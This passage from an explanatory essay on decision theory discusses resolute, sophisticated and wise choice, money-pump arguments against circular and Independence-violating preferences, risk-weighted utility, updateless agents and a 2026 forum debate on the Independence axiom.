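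The natural reason is that A and B are what she can now get. Her ticket is good, and she cannot bring back the risk that it was worthless. She can reply that her choice still settles which prospect she faced at the start. It was ApC if she takes A, and BpC, the one she wanted, if she keeps B. But it is hard to say why she should now want it to have been BpC. In Bradley and Stefánsson's example, a decision maker who ignores the result of her coin toss takes away a chance that mattered to someone else. Our agent's earlier chances matter only to her, and she already knows how the first one turned out.

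This is a strong case against an agent who grants that A is now better and can cite only her plan in favour of B. It has much less force against an agent who keeps B because of her attitude to risk, and it doesn't refute her if she really cares about her overall chances as they stood at the start. Gustafsson lists Decision-Tree Separability among the assumptions of his argument for Independence, and his criticisms of resolute choice are largely a defence of that assumption.

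Thoma instead questions the first premise. She argues that we should judge choices by the agent's more basic desires, since the agent's preferences between whole options may not represent these desires accurately. The same desires may also permit several preferences. Our agent wants a lot of money and wants to avoid ending up with nothing, and these desires may not settle whether she should take A or B. If they don't, she can take either without failing to serve her ends, which shows only that she may keep her plan to take B, not that she must. On Thoma's view, an agent has conclusive reason to obey expected utility theory only if she wants her dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations.

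### Plans that decide between options the agent doesn't rank

The conservative approach is much less demanding, since the agent follows her plan unless she prefers not to. Gustafsson finds it in Rabinowicz's work, though he is unsure whether Rabinowicz regards departing from the plan as irrational or only thinks that an agent can reasonably expect to follow it. Our agent would swap, because she prefers A. The approach makes a difference when an agent is indifferent between her options or can't rank them.

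The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of Broome's in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that neither obeying nor refusing is better, and that they aren't equally good either. Abraham decides to obey and sets out for the mountain, where he could still turn back. Doing so may be neither better nor worse than going through with the sacrifice, but it would be worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust.

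An agent who follows the conservative approach would avoid this result by carrying out the sacrifice, but it is hard to believe that rationality requires the sacrifice. Gustafsson's general objection is that if an agent doesn't prefer following the plan to departing from it, departing doesn't seem irrational. Turning back may make Abraham's decision to set out look irrational, but that doesn't make it irrational to turn back.

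### Wise choice

*Between Sophistication and Resolution* (Rabinowicz 2020) defends wise choice, a position between sophisticated and resolute choice. A wise chooser works backwards from the end of the tree, as a sophisticated one does, but she predicts her later choices by supposing that she has reached a node after adopting a certain plan and running certain risks, and considering what she prefers on that supposition. Her plan and her past can therefore affect what it is rational for her to do later, so she doesn't accept separability. Unlike a resolute chooser, she doesn't assume that she should choose in a tree as she would if picking a whole plan once and for all. She won't adopt even the plan with the best prospect if she predicts that she won't follow it.

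In our example, whether she would keep her plan depends on how much dropping it would bother her. Suppose dropping it would make the million worse by 0.10. She then predicts that she would keep B, so she doesn't pay the fee, and her plan is worth 0.55. If dropping it would make the million worse by only 0.05, she predicts that she would swap, so she pays the fee, and doing so is worth 0.53. In both cases she does what she prefers when the time comes, so she has a good answer to the argument for swapping.

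Wise choice works well when having a plan, or having run a risk, changes what someone will later prefer, as it does for Machina's mother after her coin toss and for people who care about finishing what they start. But it doesn't help the agent we began with, who still prefers A after making her plan. She should do what a sophisticated chooser would. Similarly, a wise chooser can get the scholar's million only if forming the intention to drink the toxin would make her prefer to drink it in the morning.

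Rabinowicz also considers whether we could redescribe a wise chooser's decision problem so that she counts as a sophisticated one. He thinks this is possible but has drawbacks and limits. One way is to count her plan and the risks she has run as part of the outcomes. We would still have to decide whether it is rational for her to care about that plan and those risks, and we can't determine this from her skill at predicting her own choices.

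## Whether resolute agents escape money pumps

Keeping her plans might save an agent money, even if rationality doesn't require her to keep them. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew about all the offers in advance. Many philosophers conclude that something is wrong with the preferences that make this possible. A common objection, which Gustafsson tries to answer, is that a resolute agent can plan to refuse the offers and then carry out her plan.

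### Pumps for circular preferences

The best-known pumps work against circular preferences. Here A, B and C can be any three prospects, rather than the earlier sure million, coin toss and nothing. In an example from 1955, a dean has three contracts for a job candidate.

| Contract | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

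She prefers A to B, and B to C, because in each case the more prestigious job pays only slightly less. But she prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. So A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

The candidate starts with contract A. The dean offers to exchange it for C, then C for B, and finally B for A if she pays him $20. She prefers even A− (contract A minus the $20) to B, so if she treats each offer as the only one, she accepts all three and has paid $20 for the contract she started with.

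She can avoid this by working backwards. If she reached the third offer, she would accept it and end up with A−. At the second offer, she therefore compares C with A− and keeps C. At the first, she compares A with C and trades, so she makes only one exchange and pays nothing.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz gets around this defence with a persistent exploiter. The dean makes three offers whatever the candidate does, and if she refuses one, he makes it again. Refusing no longer ends the series and only leaves her one exchange behind. She always prefers to be one exchange further on, so she accepts every time and ends up with A−.

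This pump depends on what she would do after making a mistake. Suppose she believes that if she accepted the first offer, she would later turn down her last chance to exchange C for B. Accepting the first offer would then leave her with C, because at the second stage she would rather keep C than move on to B and then A−. If she refuses the first offer, she will get C at the second stage and B at the third. She prefers B to C, so she refuses and never pays. She expects to choose irrationally in one situation, but she could reach it only by irrationally accepting the first offer. To rule out this belief, we have to assume that she would keep choosing rationally, and trusting herself to do so, even after choosing irrationally.

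*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a pump that doesn't need this assumption. In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate again starts with A, but the dean asks for his $20 first. If she pays, she keeps A. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses again, he offers C for A. The series ends once she pays or accepts a trade.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses and then works backwards | Sophisticated choice | Resolute choice, with a plan to keep A |
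|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A− | B | Accept | Refuse |
| Second | B | C | Accept | Refuse |
| Third | C | A | Accept | Refuse |

The sophisticated candidate would take C at the third offer. At the second, she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. This means that at the first she is choosing between A− and B, so she takes A−, paying the dean to make no more offers.

This result assumes only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to be rational, at nodes that she can reach without an irrational choice. Suppose she could rationally refuse the first offer. Then she would still be rational at the second. If she could also rationally refuse that one, she would know that she was going to take C at the third. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B would be irrational, and she would accept it. Since she prefers A− to B, it was irrational to refuse the first offer.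 This proof works because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, so we don't have to predict what she would do after a mistake.

The amount can also be much larger than $20. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series so that it starts at just over a million dollars and each offer costs one cent less than the one before. If one extra cent never reverses her preference between neighbouring options, she pays the million at the first offer.

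A resolute candidate can plan to refuse every offer, and she keeps A for free. Her plan is hardest to follow at the third offer, because by then the dean can't take any money from her and is offering a contract she prefers.

### Which plan a circular chooser should adopt

Instead of refusing everything, she could refuse twice and take C, which she prefers to A, or refuse once and take B, which she prefers to C. If a plan is acceptable only when she prefers no other available plan to it, she has no acceptable plan.

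The political scientist Thomas Schwartz proposed a more permissive standard, which Gustafsson calls the Uncovered-Choice Rule. It permits an option X unless some available option Y is better than both X and everything that X is better than. In the Upfront Money Pump, the rule gives the following results.

| Option | Better than | Worse than | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A−, B | C | Yes, because C isn't better than B |
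| B | C | A, A− | Yes, because neither A nor A− is better than C |
| C | A, A− | B | Yes, because B isn't better than A or A− |
| A− | B | A, C | No, because A is also better than B |

A resolute candidate who follows this rule never plans to pay. But the rule doesn't determine which of the three contracts she should aim for, and whichever she picks, she could have had one she prefers.

The rule protects her only if she is also resolute. In the dean's original series, a naive candidate could permissibly plan to make two exchanges and keep B. When the third offer came, she would apply the rule again to the only options left, B and A−. A would no longer be available to rule out A−, so she would pay.

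Resoluteness isn't enough either unless she has a suitable rule. Schwartz also proposed a rule that permits every option in the smallest groups where nothing outside the group is better than anything inside it. Here the only such group contains all four options, because A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ A−. The rule therefore permits A−, so a candidate who followed it could resolutely carry out a plan to pay the dean.

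Some agents may have no acceptable option. Rabinowicz calls a circle of preferences benign if at least one of the options is worthy of choice when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. A resolute agent with a benign circle can pick a worthy outcome and follow a plan that leads to it, but if the circle is vicious, she has no plan to be resolute about. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that every set of options contains a worthy one, but much of a resolute agent's protection against money pumps then depends on that assumption when her preferences are circular.

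### The pump for Independence

The agent with the ticket doesn't have this difficulty. From here on, A is again the sure million, B the coin toss for $3M, and C nothing. Gul's rule assigns a single value to each of her plans, and the plan to keep B for free has the highest value.

Gustafsson calls her decision tree with the fee the Independence Money Pump. At the first node, an exploiter offers to fix B for a fee of 0.02. At the later node, which she reaches only if she declines and her ticket is good, he offers to swap B for A. The sophisticated agent pays the fee and gets 0.53, while the resolute agent keeps the same gamble for free and gets 0.55.

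As in the Upfront Money Pump, the argument needs only the weaker assumption about future rationality. If the agent could rationally decline to pay, she would still be rational at the later node. She would then swap, and would know this in advance, so declining would give her a prospect she likes less than paying. But her losses are more limited than the candidate's. An exploiter can charge her at most 0.05 in this tree, because that is the difference between the plan to keep B and the plan to swap.

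This pump might not catch everyone with the Allais preferences, since someone can have those preferences without having a preference between the two gambles on tickets 90–100. Gustafsson has another pump for such agents. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets L2 or L3. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to exchange L2 for L1, or L3 for L4, each for a small fee. She prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, so she would accept either exchange. The next table gives her overall chances before the toss, leaving out the fees.

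| Plan | $5M | $1M | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both exchanges | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Accept both exchanges | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Accept only L4 for L3 | 10% | 44.5% | 45.5% |
| Accept only L1 for L2 | 0% | 55.5% | 44.5% |

By accepting both exchanges, she pays two fees for the chances she already had. Before the toss, the exploiter lets her cancel the exchanges for a single fee. The sophisticated agent pays it because she expects to pay two fees otherwise. The resolute agent compares all the plans at the start. She may prefer one of the last two, but she never pays to get the first.

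An agent who violates Independence therefore has a stronger case for resoluteness than the candidate does. At the start, the agent prefers her plan to every other available plan, so she doesn't need a special rule to select it. The candidate's plan protects her from the dean, but there was always another plan she would rather have carried out.

### Whether escaping the pump answers the argument

A way to avoid losing money to a money pump may not answer the money-pump argument, which concludes that the agent's preferences are irrational. Gustafsson assumes that if certain preferences would force someone to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how common exploiters are.

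Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig report that people don't let others pump them continuously. Gustafsson doesn't think this matters, because if people escape by revising their preferences, they have learned the lesson of the money-pump argument.

This is a good answer to a candidate who stops preferring C to A. But a resolute candidate may still prefer C to A, and would take C if the dean offered her only those two contracts. She refuses C at the third offer because she has given up separability, so that preference doesn't decide her choice at every node.

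Separability is one of the argument's premises. Without it, we can't infer from her preference for C over A that she would accept the third offer, so we can't work back to the conclusion that she pays at the first. A resolute agent can accept the other premises. She can agree that paying for what one could keep for free is irrational, and she can predict her own later choices, but she predicts that she will refuse.

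So the argument can't be used against someone who rejects separability unless there is an independent reason to accept it. The pump shows only that she can't keep her preferences, accept separability and avoid paying. Gustafsson blames the preferences, while McClennen blames separability. Separability is harder to resist in the candidate's case because, apart from her plan, she has never had a reason to end up with A rather than C.

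In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson (2020) tries to avoid the premise by appealing only to the idea that an agent shouldn't act against her own preferences. He assumes that, at any node she could reach, a rational agent wouldn't follow a plan if she preferred the prospect of another plan available there. Someone with the Allais preferences must violate this principle in the coin-toss tree, either before the toss, if she accepts both exchanges, or after it, if she refuses one. But the principle compares plans at a later node only by what can still happen, so a resolute agent will reject it for the same reason she rejects separability.

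Thoma objects, as Gustafsson reports it, that money-pump arguments combine two standards for judging how well an agent serves her ends. The first requires her to bring about, at each moment, the prospect she then most prefers, which supports backward induction. The second requires her to do well by her preferences over the prospects open to her at the start, which explains why paying for B is a mistake. The sophisticated agent meets the first standard and the resolute agent meets the second. Gustafsson asks why an agent shouldn't have to meet both, since they never conflict for anyone who maximizes expected utility. He thinks that if her preferences make her fail one of them, that only confirms that the preferences are irrational.

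His reply works if we have independent reasons to accept both standards. Expected-utility maximizers can meet both, but it doesn't follow that everyone should. An agent who accepts only the second can say she has never failed by any standard she recognizes.

### Whether being exploitable is irrational at all

Rabinowicz thinks the pump works against a sophisticated candidate without proving that she is irrational, because her preferences may be well grounded. For example, someone choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments might compare the shades of the red, blue and green balls in turn. If she can see large differences in shade but not small ones, each box may win one comparison and lose another, which gives her circular preferences without any obvious mistake.

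He supports this with a case about beliefs. Suppose an agent expects somebody to brainwash her into being too sceptical about some hypothesis. She has good reason not to adopt that sceptical opinion now. But a persistent bookmaker who knows her opinions can offer her one set of bets now and perhaps another after the brainwashing, so that she accepts them all and loses money whatever happens. It seems wrong to call her present beliefs irrational because a bookmaker can exploit her in this way.

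Rabinowicz admits that the comparison is open to question, since the candidate doesn't expect her judgement to get worse. His other comparison is with a married couple who share their property. Of three things they could own, x, y and z, the wife likes y best and z least, while the husband likes z more than y. An exploiter can charge the wife to exchange x for y, then the husband to exchange y for z, and then the wife to exchange z for x. The couple lose money, though neither has circular preferences. Rabinowicz suggests that a person who can't control her later choices is in much the same position. Resoluteness would help her, but he doesn't think rationality requires it.

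Gustafsson answers a similar defence by arguing that the candidate's successive selves, unlike the couple, should have no trouble coordinating, because they all have the same preferences and each knows what the earlier ones did. But they can coordinate on keeping A only if the last self turns down C, and under separability only her preference between A and C should guide her at that node. If it is reasonable to expect her selves to coordinate, it seems reasonable to let them use a plan.

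A plan can be useful even to someone with ordinary preferences. In one of Gustafsson's cases, an exploiter makes an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's winnings. She can stop at any point and keep the money, but if she never stops, she has to return it all and pay a penalty. She can't sensibly expect to accept every offer, because then she would do better to refuse the first. She could plan to stop after a very large number of trades, but at that point she would prefer to make one more. Gustafsson thinks such a plan is too arbitrary to guide her and suggests that she walk away with what she had at the start. A resolute agent could stop where she had planned to and keep the winnings. Nobody will ever face an endless series of offers, so the case supports resoluteness only to a limited extent.

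### Offers the agent didn't foresee

All these defences assume that the agent knows the whole tree when she makes her plan. Suppose instead that the agent with the ticket starts with ApC and expects no offers. A stranger offers her BpC in exchange for ApC and a fee of 0.02. She accepts, since this raises the value of her prospect from 0.50 to 0.53. Her ticket turns out to be good, and the stranger unexpectedly offers her A in exchange for B and another 0.02.

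If she is resolute in McClennen's sense, she has no plan that covers this offer. She compares A minus both fees, worth 0.96, with B minus one fee, worth 0.897, and accepts. She now has the million she would have had anyway, minus 0.04 in fees. If her ticket had been bad, she would have won nothing and lost 0.02 in fees. Either way, she would have done better to refuse both offers.

An agent who follows Machina's rule escapes the money pump. When the second offer comes, she takes into account the risk she has already run. Accepting would lower the value of her original prospect from 0.53 to 0.47, so she refuses.

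Gustafsson and Rabinowicz both hold that a loss doesn't show irrationality if the exploiter knew something the agent didn't. McClennen's agent didn't know the stranger's offer was coming, so her loss is no evidence against her preferences. It does show that a plan protects her only against the offers it covers.

She might therefore adopt a general policy of never completing a money pump. How well this works depends on what the policy forbids. Jaffray says that an agent falls victim to a money pump when she pays a fee and returns to an earlier decision position. A policy against that would not help in the Upfront Money Pump, where the candidate pays before exchanging anything and never returns to an earlier position.

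Gustafsson discusses a broader, forward-looking policy called "self-regulation", which he takes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent who follows it avoids any option that could lead, through later choices she may rationally make, to a prospect she wouldn't have chosen from all the plans available at the start. If the candidate follows the Uncovered-Choice Rule, this policy stops her from paying the dean but doesn't make her keep A. At the second offer, she expects to take C if she refuses, so she accepts B. She avoids the pump but ends up with a contract she likes less than A−, which she would have had by paying the $20.

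The policy can also fail. Suppose the candidate has a lottery ticket that gives her an equal chance of each contract. She can pay the dean $20 at the start to make no further offers. Otherwise, after the draw, he will offer to swap the contract she has won for one she prefers, for $40. She would accept any of these swaps, so if she doesn't pay the $20, she will still have an equal chance of each contract, but will be $40 poorer. Both options lead to something worse than the free lottery, so the policy can't rule out either of them, and she pays the $20. She could keep the lottery for free by planning to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, but this takes resoluteness, not just a policy of looking ahead.

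A simpler policy would be to refuse any trade that would complete a pump, whatever else is on offer. In the stranger's case, McClennen's agent would then keep B at the second offer. By her preferences at that node, keeping B would be 0.063 worse than trading, and she could no longer get A for free. Gustafsson would say that she was honouring a sunk cost. She could answer, as before, that she still cares about her chances as they stood at the start, but that reason for refusing the trade has nothing to do with pumps.

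### Plans that need no act against preference

Keeping a plan is easier to defend when the agent has no preference between her options. Suppose she can't rank an apple and an orange, even when either one comes with a small fee. Gustafsson argues that such incomplete preferences also expose her to a money pump. She starts with the apple and knows she will get the following offers until she accepts one.

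| Offer | If she accepts | What she might end up with if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Apple, minus one fee | Apple minus two fees, or orange |
| Second | Apple, minus two fees | Orange |
| Third | Orange | Apple, or orange minus one fee |
| Fourth | Orange, minus one fee | Apple |

The last column assumes that she works backwards and, as a precaution, avoids going on if this might turn out worse than stopping and couldn't turn out better. She might accept or refuse the fourth offer, since she can't rank the options. Refusing the third might therefore leave her with an orange and a fee to pay, so she would accept the orange. She might also accept or refuse the second. Refusing the first might therefore cost her two fees and can't get her anything she prefers to the apple minus one fee, so she pays one fee to keep the apple.

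Suppose she takes the conservative approach, planning to refuse every offer and keeping to the plan unless she prefers not to. She refuses the first two offers because she prefers the apple to the apple minus a fee, and the other two because she doesn't prefer the orange, with or without a fee, to the apple. She keeps the apple for free and never acts against a preference. She also has no trouble finding a plan, because she prefers nothing available to the apple, whereas the candidate can always find a contract she prefers.

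Gustafsson agrees that this would defeat his argument if rationality required her to keep such a plan, but he denies that it does. He sees nothing irrational in her taking the orange and paying the fee at the fourth offer, since she doesn't prefer the apple. One might reply that she needs only to know that she will keep her plan, whether or not rationality requires it. If she is certain that she will refuse the later offers, she doesn't need to guard against accepting them.

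He replies with a case in which she refuses the third offer and then takes the orange minus a fee, although she could have had the orange for free. Her two choices together would be irrational, so at least one of them must be. He blames the first, because the second was between options she couldn't rank. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later. He concludes that refusing the third offer is irrational even if she later keeps the apple, no matter how sure she was that she would.

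This is hard to accept, because if she knows she will keep the apple, it seems a mistake to pay a fee to protect herself from a choice she isn't going to make. A plan-keeper would place the mistake at the second choice, where she would have dropped her plan for something worse than an option she had just refused. Gustafsson acknowledges that he rules this out by assuming separability. That assumption is much less plausible here, where the plan only settles a choice that her preferences leave open, than it was at the dean's third offer, where keeping the plan meant turning down a contract the candidate preferred.

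## What a resolute agent maximizes

A resolute agent is maximizing even when she holds on to a coin toss though she would rather have a sure million. She gives every plan in the tree a value and carries out the plan with the highest one. For our agent, Gul's rule assigns 0.55 to keeping B and 0.50 to swapping to A. She differs from a textbook maximizer because her values aren't expected utilities and because she compares whole plans rather than what is left of them at each node.

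### One utility function for each tree

Within a single tree, we can always find a utility function that makes our agent look like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. With β = 1, the value of a prospect is the point at which expected elation is twice expected disappointment. Let V be the value of her best plan. We score each outcome by how far its utility exceeds V or, if it falls short, by minus twice the shortfall. The best plan then has an average score of 0. Any plan with a lower value has a negative average, because its expected elation is twice its expected disappointment only when both are measured from a point below V. Her best plan therefore maximizes expected utility when we treat the scores as utilities.

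The next table rescales these utilities so that $0 has utility 0 and $1M has utility 1. An expected-utility maximizer takes B over A when the utility of $3M is above 2.

| Problem | V | Fitted utility of $3M | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket, with nothing if it is bad | 0.55 | 2.13 | B |
| Ticket, with $3M if it is bad | 1.375 | 2.06 | B |
| Ticket, with $1M if it is bad | 1 | 1.88 | A |
| A or B, with no earlier risk | 1 | 1.88 | A |

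Someone who saw only her choices in the original ticket problem could not distinguish her from an expected-utility maximizer who valued $3M at 2.13. The fitted function changes between problems because V changes, and no single function fits both the first row and the last. She rejects Hammond's conclusion that one function must fit all her trees.

### Which plans fit some utility function

Other ways of valuing plans can lead an agent to a choice that no expected-utility maximizer would make, even in a single decision tree. Suppose our agent's later choice included a third option, D, with a 20% chance of $3M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 30% chance of nothing. Neither A nor B is clearly better than D, since A offers no chance of $3M and B leaves a larger chance of nothing. But no expected-utility maximizer would choose D, because she would prefer it to A only if $3M were worth at least 2.5 times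 as much to her as $1M, and to B only if $3M were worth at most 1.67 times as much.

A fair coin toss between A and B gives a 25% chance of $3M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 25% chance of nothing, which is clearly better than D. Its expected utility is the average of A's and B's, so at least one of them must also be better than D.

In any tree with finitely many plans and outcomes, a plan is optimal for some utility function that ranks the outcomes as the agent does if and only if no mixture of the available plans dominates it. A mixture dominates a plan if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. Without the requirement that the function rank outcomes as the agent does, every plan would be optimal for a function that gave all outcomes the same utility.

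Peter Fishburn's 1974 theorem on convex stochastic dominance has the same form. Roughly, if every increasing utility function ranks some member of a set above a given prospect, then a single mixture of the set's members has higher expected utility than that prospect under all those functions. So even if no other single plan dominates the agent's chosen plan, a mixture of plans may dominate it, and then the chosen plan doesn't maximize expected utility for any increasing utility function.

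Our agent always meets this condition. Gul's rule never ranks a mixture above both of the prospects in it, and it values D at 0.81, less than either A or B. Machina's mother does rank a mixture above both of its prospects, since she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. If we describe the outcomes only by who gets the treat, expected utility can at best rank her three options equally. An agent with a strong enough taste for mixtures could choose D when she has no coin to toss.

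### Two gambles or one plan

If each tree has its own utility function, it matters what counts as one tree. Suppose an agent's utility is linear in money, and someone offers her an even chance of winning 1.8 or losing 1. With r(q) = q/(2 − q), the gamble is worth −1 + (1/3) × 2.8 ≈ −0.067, so she refuses it.

Now suppose she knows that she will get the same offer twice, with independent results, and will learn the first result before she decides about the second gamble. Some of her plans have three possible results, so she needs a rule for more than two outcomes. Buchak's theory starts with the worst result and adds each step up to a better one, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that far. Taking both gambles gives a 1/4 chance of 3.6, a 1/2 chance of 0.8 and a 1/4 chance of −2, so it is worth

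−2 + r(3/4) × 2.8 + r(1/4) × 2.8 = −2 + 1.68 + 0.40 = 0.08.

| Plan | Possible results | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | 3.6, 0.8 or −2 | 0.08 |
| Take the first, and the second only after losing | 1.8, 0.8 or −2 | 0.013 |
| Take the first, and the second only after winning | 3.6, 0.8 or −1 | 0 |
| Take neither | 0 | 0 |
| Take exactly one | 1.8 or −1 | −0.067 |

Taking both gambles is the best plan. Gul's rule treats three outcomes differently and values this plan at 0.24, but also ranks it first. A resolute agent therefore accepts both gambles. A sophisticated agent knows that she will refuse the second, because it is worth −0.067 on its own, whatever she has already won or lost. The first gamble is then the only one she could end up taking, so she refuses that too. A naive agent takes the first because she plans to take both, but then refuses the second, which is the worst plan in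 the table.

When the resolute agent reaches the second gamble, she faces the same gamble she would refuse if it were her only offer. Suppose she gets one offer a day. She refuses every gamble if she plans each morning for that day only, but accepts them all if she plans two days at a time. In both cases she has the same utilities and attitude to risk, and she keeps every plan she makes.

This matters more as the number of gambles grows. A plan to take a hundred of them has an expected gain of 40 and less than a 0.2% chance of an overall loss. By Buchak's formula the plan is worth about 34.5, and an agent who plans one day at a time forgoes all of that value.

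### How far back the tree should go

The economist Paul Samuelson described a real case like this in 1963. He had offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. In her thesis, Thoma explains why this answer is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximizer who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series must also refuse the series. Whatever has happened so far, the last bet lowers his expected utility, so he would do better with 99 bets than with 100. The same argument applies to the 99th bet, and so on back to the first. Stephen Ross later showed that an expected-utility maximizer can give the colleague's answer if he would accept the single bet at some of those levels of wealth.

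Buchak's theory seems to do better, because it can recommend refusing one bet and accepting a hundred. But Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that this advantage disappears when a resolute agent frames her choices as she should. A person who turns down one favourable bet will face many other risky choices. If she should include everything relevant in her decision problem and carry out the best plan, she should accept the single bet as part of a long series. Thoma concludes that Buchak's theory gives roughly the same advice as expected utility theory, so it no longer explains the cautious choices that made it attractive.

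The same thing happens to our agent's preference for the sure million. Suppose she has a chance p of getting to choose between A and B, and otherwise gets nothing. The plan to take B is better if $3M is worth more to her than (4 − p)/(2 − p) times as much as $1M. Setting p to 1 and 2/3 gives the earlier thresholds of 3 and 2.5. For a one-in-a-thousand chance the threshold is about 2.0005, almost exactly that of an expected-utility maximizer. Hardly anyone expects to be offered a sure million. If her decision tree starts early enough, the offer is one unlikely branch of a larger plan, and she takes the coin toss even without a ticket.

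So if our agent's whole life is one tree, a single utility function fits everything she does in it. That function may differ from the u we gave her, because results below the overall value of her life plan count double, but she would still behave as an expected-utility maximizer. Her violation of Independence would show only in what she would have done in a life with different prospects. Thoma similarly says that the difference between having separable preferences and adjusting one's preferences within a single problem seems to collapse for someone who treats her life as one tree.

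A resolute agent can avoid this by starting her tree later, but any particular starting point is hard to justify. The natural choice for McClennen's agent is the moment when she made her plan, but it seems odd that whether she should accept a gamble today depends on whether she planned this morning or last week. She could instead group choices that she foresees and that bear on one another. This would put the two gambles in one tree, but almost any two financial decisions bear on one another to some extent, so this standard also leads towards a lifelong plan. Thoma adds that if agents can frame their problems as they like, Buchak's theory no longer describes a steady disposition towards risk. We can't say whether the agent will take the gamble until we know how she has grouped it with others.

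Thoma also questions whether an agent has to maximize the value that her own r gives to a plan. Buchak holds that people with the same desires but different attitudes to risk are equally rational, so it is hard to see what mistake an agent makes by acting on another attitude she could rationally have had.

A lifelong plan would also be very demanding. The agent would need a probability for every offer she might ever get, and would have to know what her life would be like without it. She would have to keep the same attitude to risk all her life, and the plan would have to cover offers that nobody could foresee. A single fitted utility function would make this easier, since she could decide each question as it arose, but she would first need to estimate how good her life as a whole was likely to be. The plan would also have to start before she was old enough to make one, so at most she can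 ask what plan would have been best and act on that.

### Updateless agents

Some decision theorists have proposed agents that choose in roughly this way. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies an action for each observation the agent might make. It judges policies by the probabilities it had before making any observation, then does whatever the best policy prescribes for what it has observed. Its observations can therefore affect what it does, but it keeps judging policies partly by how well they do in cases those observations have ruled out.

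A resolute agent sticks to a plan she has actually made, whereas an updateless agent may never have made one. If our agent first hears about the draw after her ticket has proved good, she has no plan to be resolute about. An updateless agent with the same attitude to risk still takes B, as Machina's agent does, because the policy of taking B looks best from the standpoint before the ticket proved good.

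Updateless agents are best known for how they behave in a different kind of problem, called counterfactual mugging. A stranger who is very good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives $10,000 to anyone who he predicts would have paid him $100 on tails. If it lands tails, he asks for the $100. Suppose you learn of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. Paying now gets you nothing, but before the toss the policy of paying had an expected gain of $4,950.

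This problem differs from an ordinary decision tree because what happens on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another. Updatelessness is a separate issue from Independence. The next table compares four agents who all give $3M a utility of 2.75 and have roughly linear utility for small sums.

| Agent | Chooses with a good ticket | Chooses between A and B with no earlier risk | Pays on tails |
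|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, maximizes expected utility | B | B | No |
| Updateless, maximizes expected utility | B | B | Yes |
| Sophisticated, uses Gul's rule | A | A | No |
| Updateless, uses Gul's rule | B | A | Yes |

The second agent pays the stranger, but its ranking of policies satisfies Independence. In an ordinary tree, it does what the first agent does, because expected-utility maximizers never want to depart from their best plan. So an updateless agent can violate Independence, but it doesn't have to.

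Updatelessness starts the decision tree before the agent has observed anything, using the agent's original probabilities. This starting point is less arbitrary than the date of the last plan. But people don't have a clear set of original probabilities, and the earlier the starting point, the closer an agent with Gul's attitude to risk comes to the lifelong planner, whose behaviour fits a single utility function.

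### The 2026 debate about Independence

In 2026 these ideas were central to a debate on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The debate began with Ihor's post *On The Independence Axiom*, which compares Independence to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for centuries to derive that postulate from the others before they found that geometries could be consistent without it. Ihor argues that decision theory can likewise do without Independence, because resolute agents can violate it and still carry out their plans and avoid money pumps.

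Ihor supports this with a 2022 comment by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumed that after making an observation, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently." An updateless agent still cares about those worlds. Garrabrant concluded that the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to give up utility theory.

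Wei Dai said in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom* that updateless decision theory, which he wrote up in 2009, came partly from doubts about Independence. He had noticed that the axiom fails for uncertainty about one's own place in the world, and Vladimir Nesov extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty. Dai's theory still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts, but only as a placeholder until someone found a better rule.

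One critic doubted that updateless agents violate Independence. Such an agent may seem to violate the axiom if we look at a single action, but it can still have an ordinary utility function and obey the axiom when it chooses between policies. The agent in the second row of the table is an example. This means that updatelessness gives no reason to drop Independence. It doesn't refute Garrabrant, though, because he needs only the claim that the usual arguments for Independence fail for an agent that doesn't update.

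Ihor also discusses a 2012 argument by Benja Fallenstein in which a genie chooses a complete plan for us. Fallenstein compares Independence to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a course of action more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. Ihor accepts that Independence is almost trivial for the genie, but objects that real agents live through their choices over time. A commenter replied that resolute and updateless agents also choose whole plans from a single standpoint, so the contrast is hard to see.

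The commenter is right, but Ihor also concedes too much. The genie can rank plans by Gul's rule. It will then prefer the plan to take B at the start, even though it will find the plan to take A more attractive if the ticket turns out to be good and no less attractive if the ticket turns out to be bad. Fallenstein's rule excludes this only if we make the disputed assumption that how the plans compare after the result should determine how they compare before it.

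Another commenter defended Independence by arguing that a 50% chance of a 50% chance of an apple should count as a 25% chance. But this principle is reduction, which our agent accepts when she works out the prospects of her plans. The same commenter asked in what sense a resolute agent prefers the safe option if she keeps the risky one even after the coin toss that leads to the choice. Someone answered that she would choose the safe option if those two were all she was ever offered, and the commenter accepted this. The answer is fair, but it relies on a choice with nothing before it, which a lifelong planner never faces.

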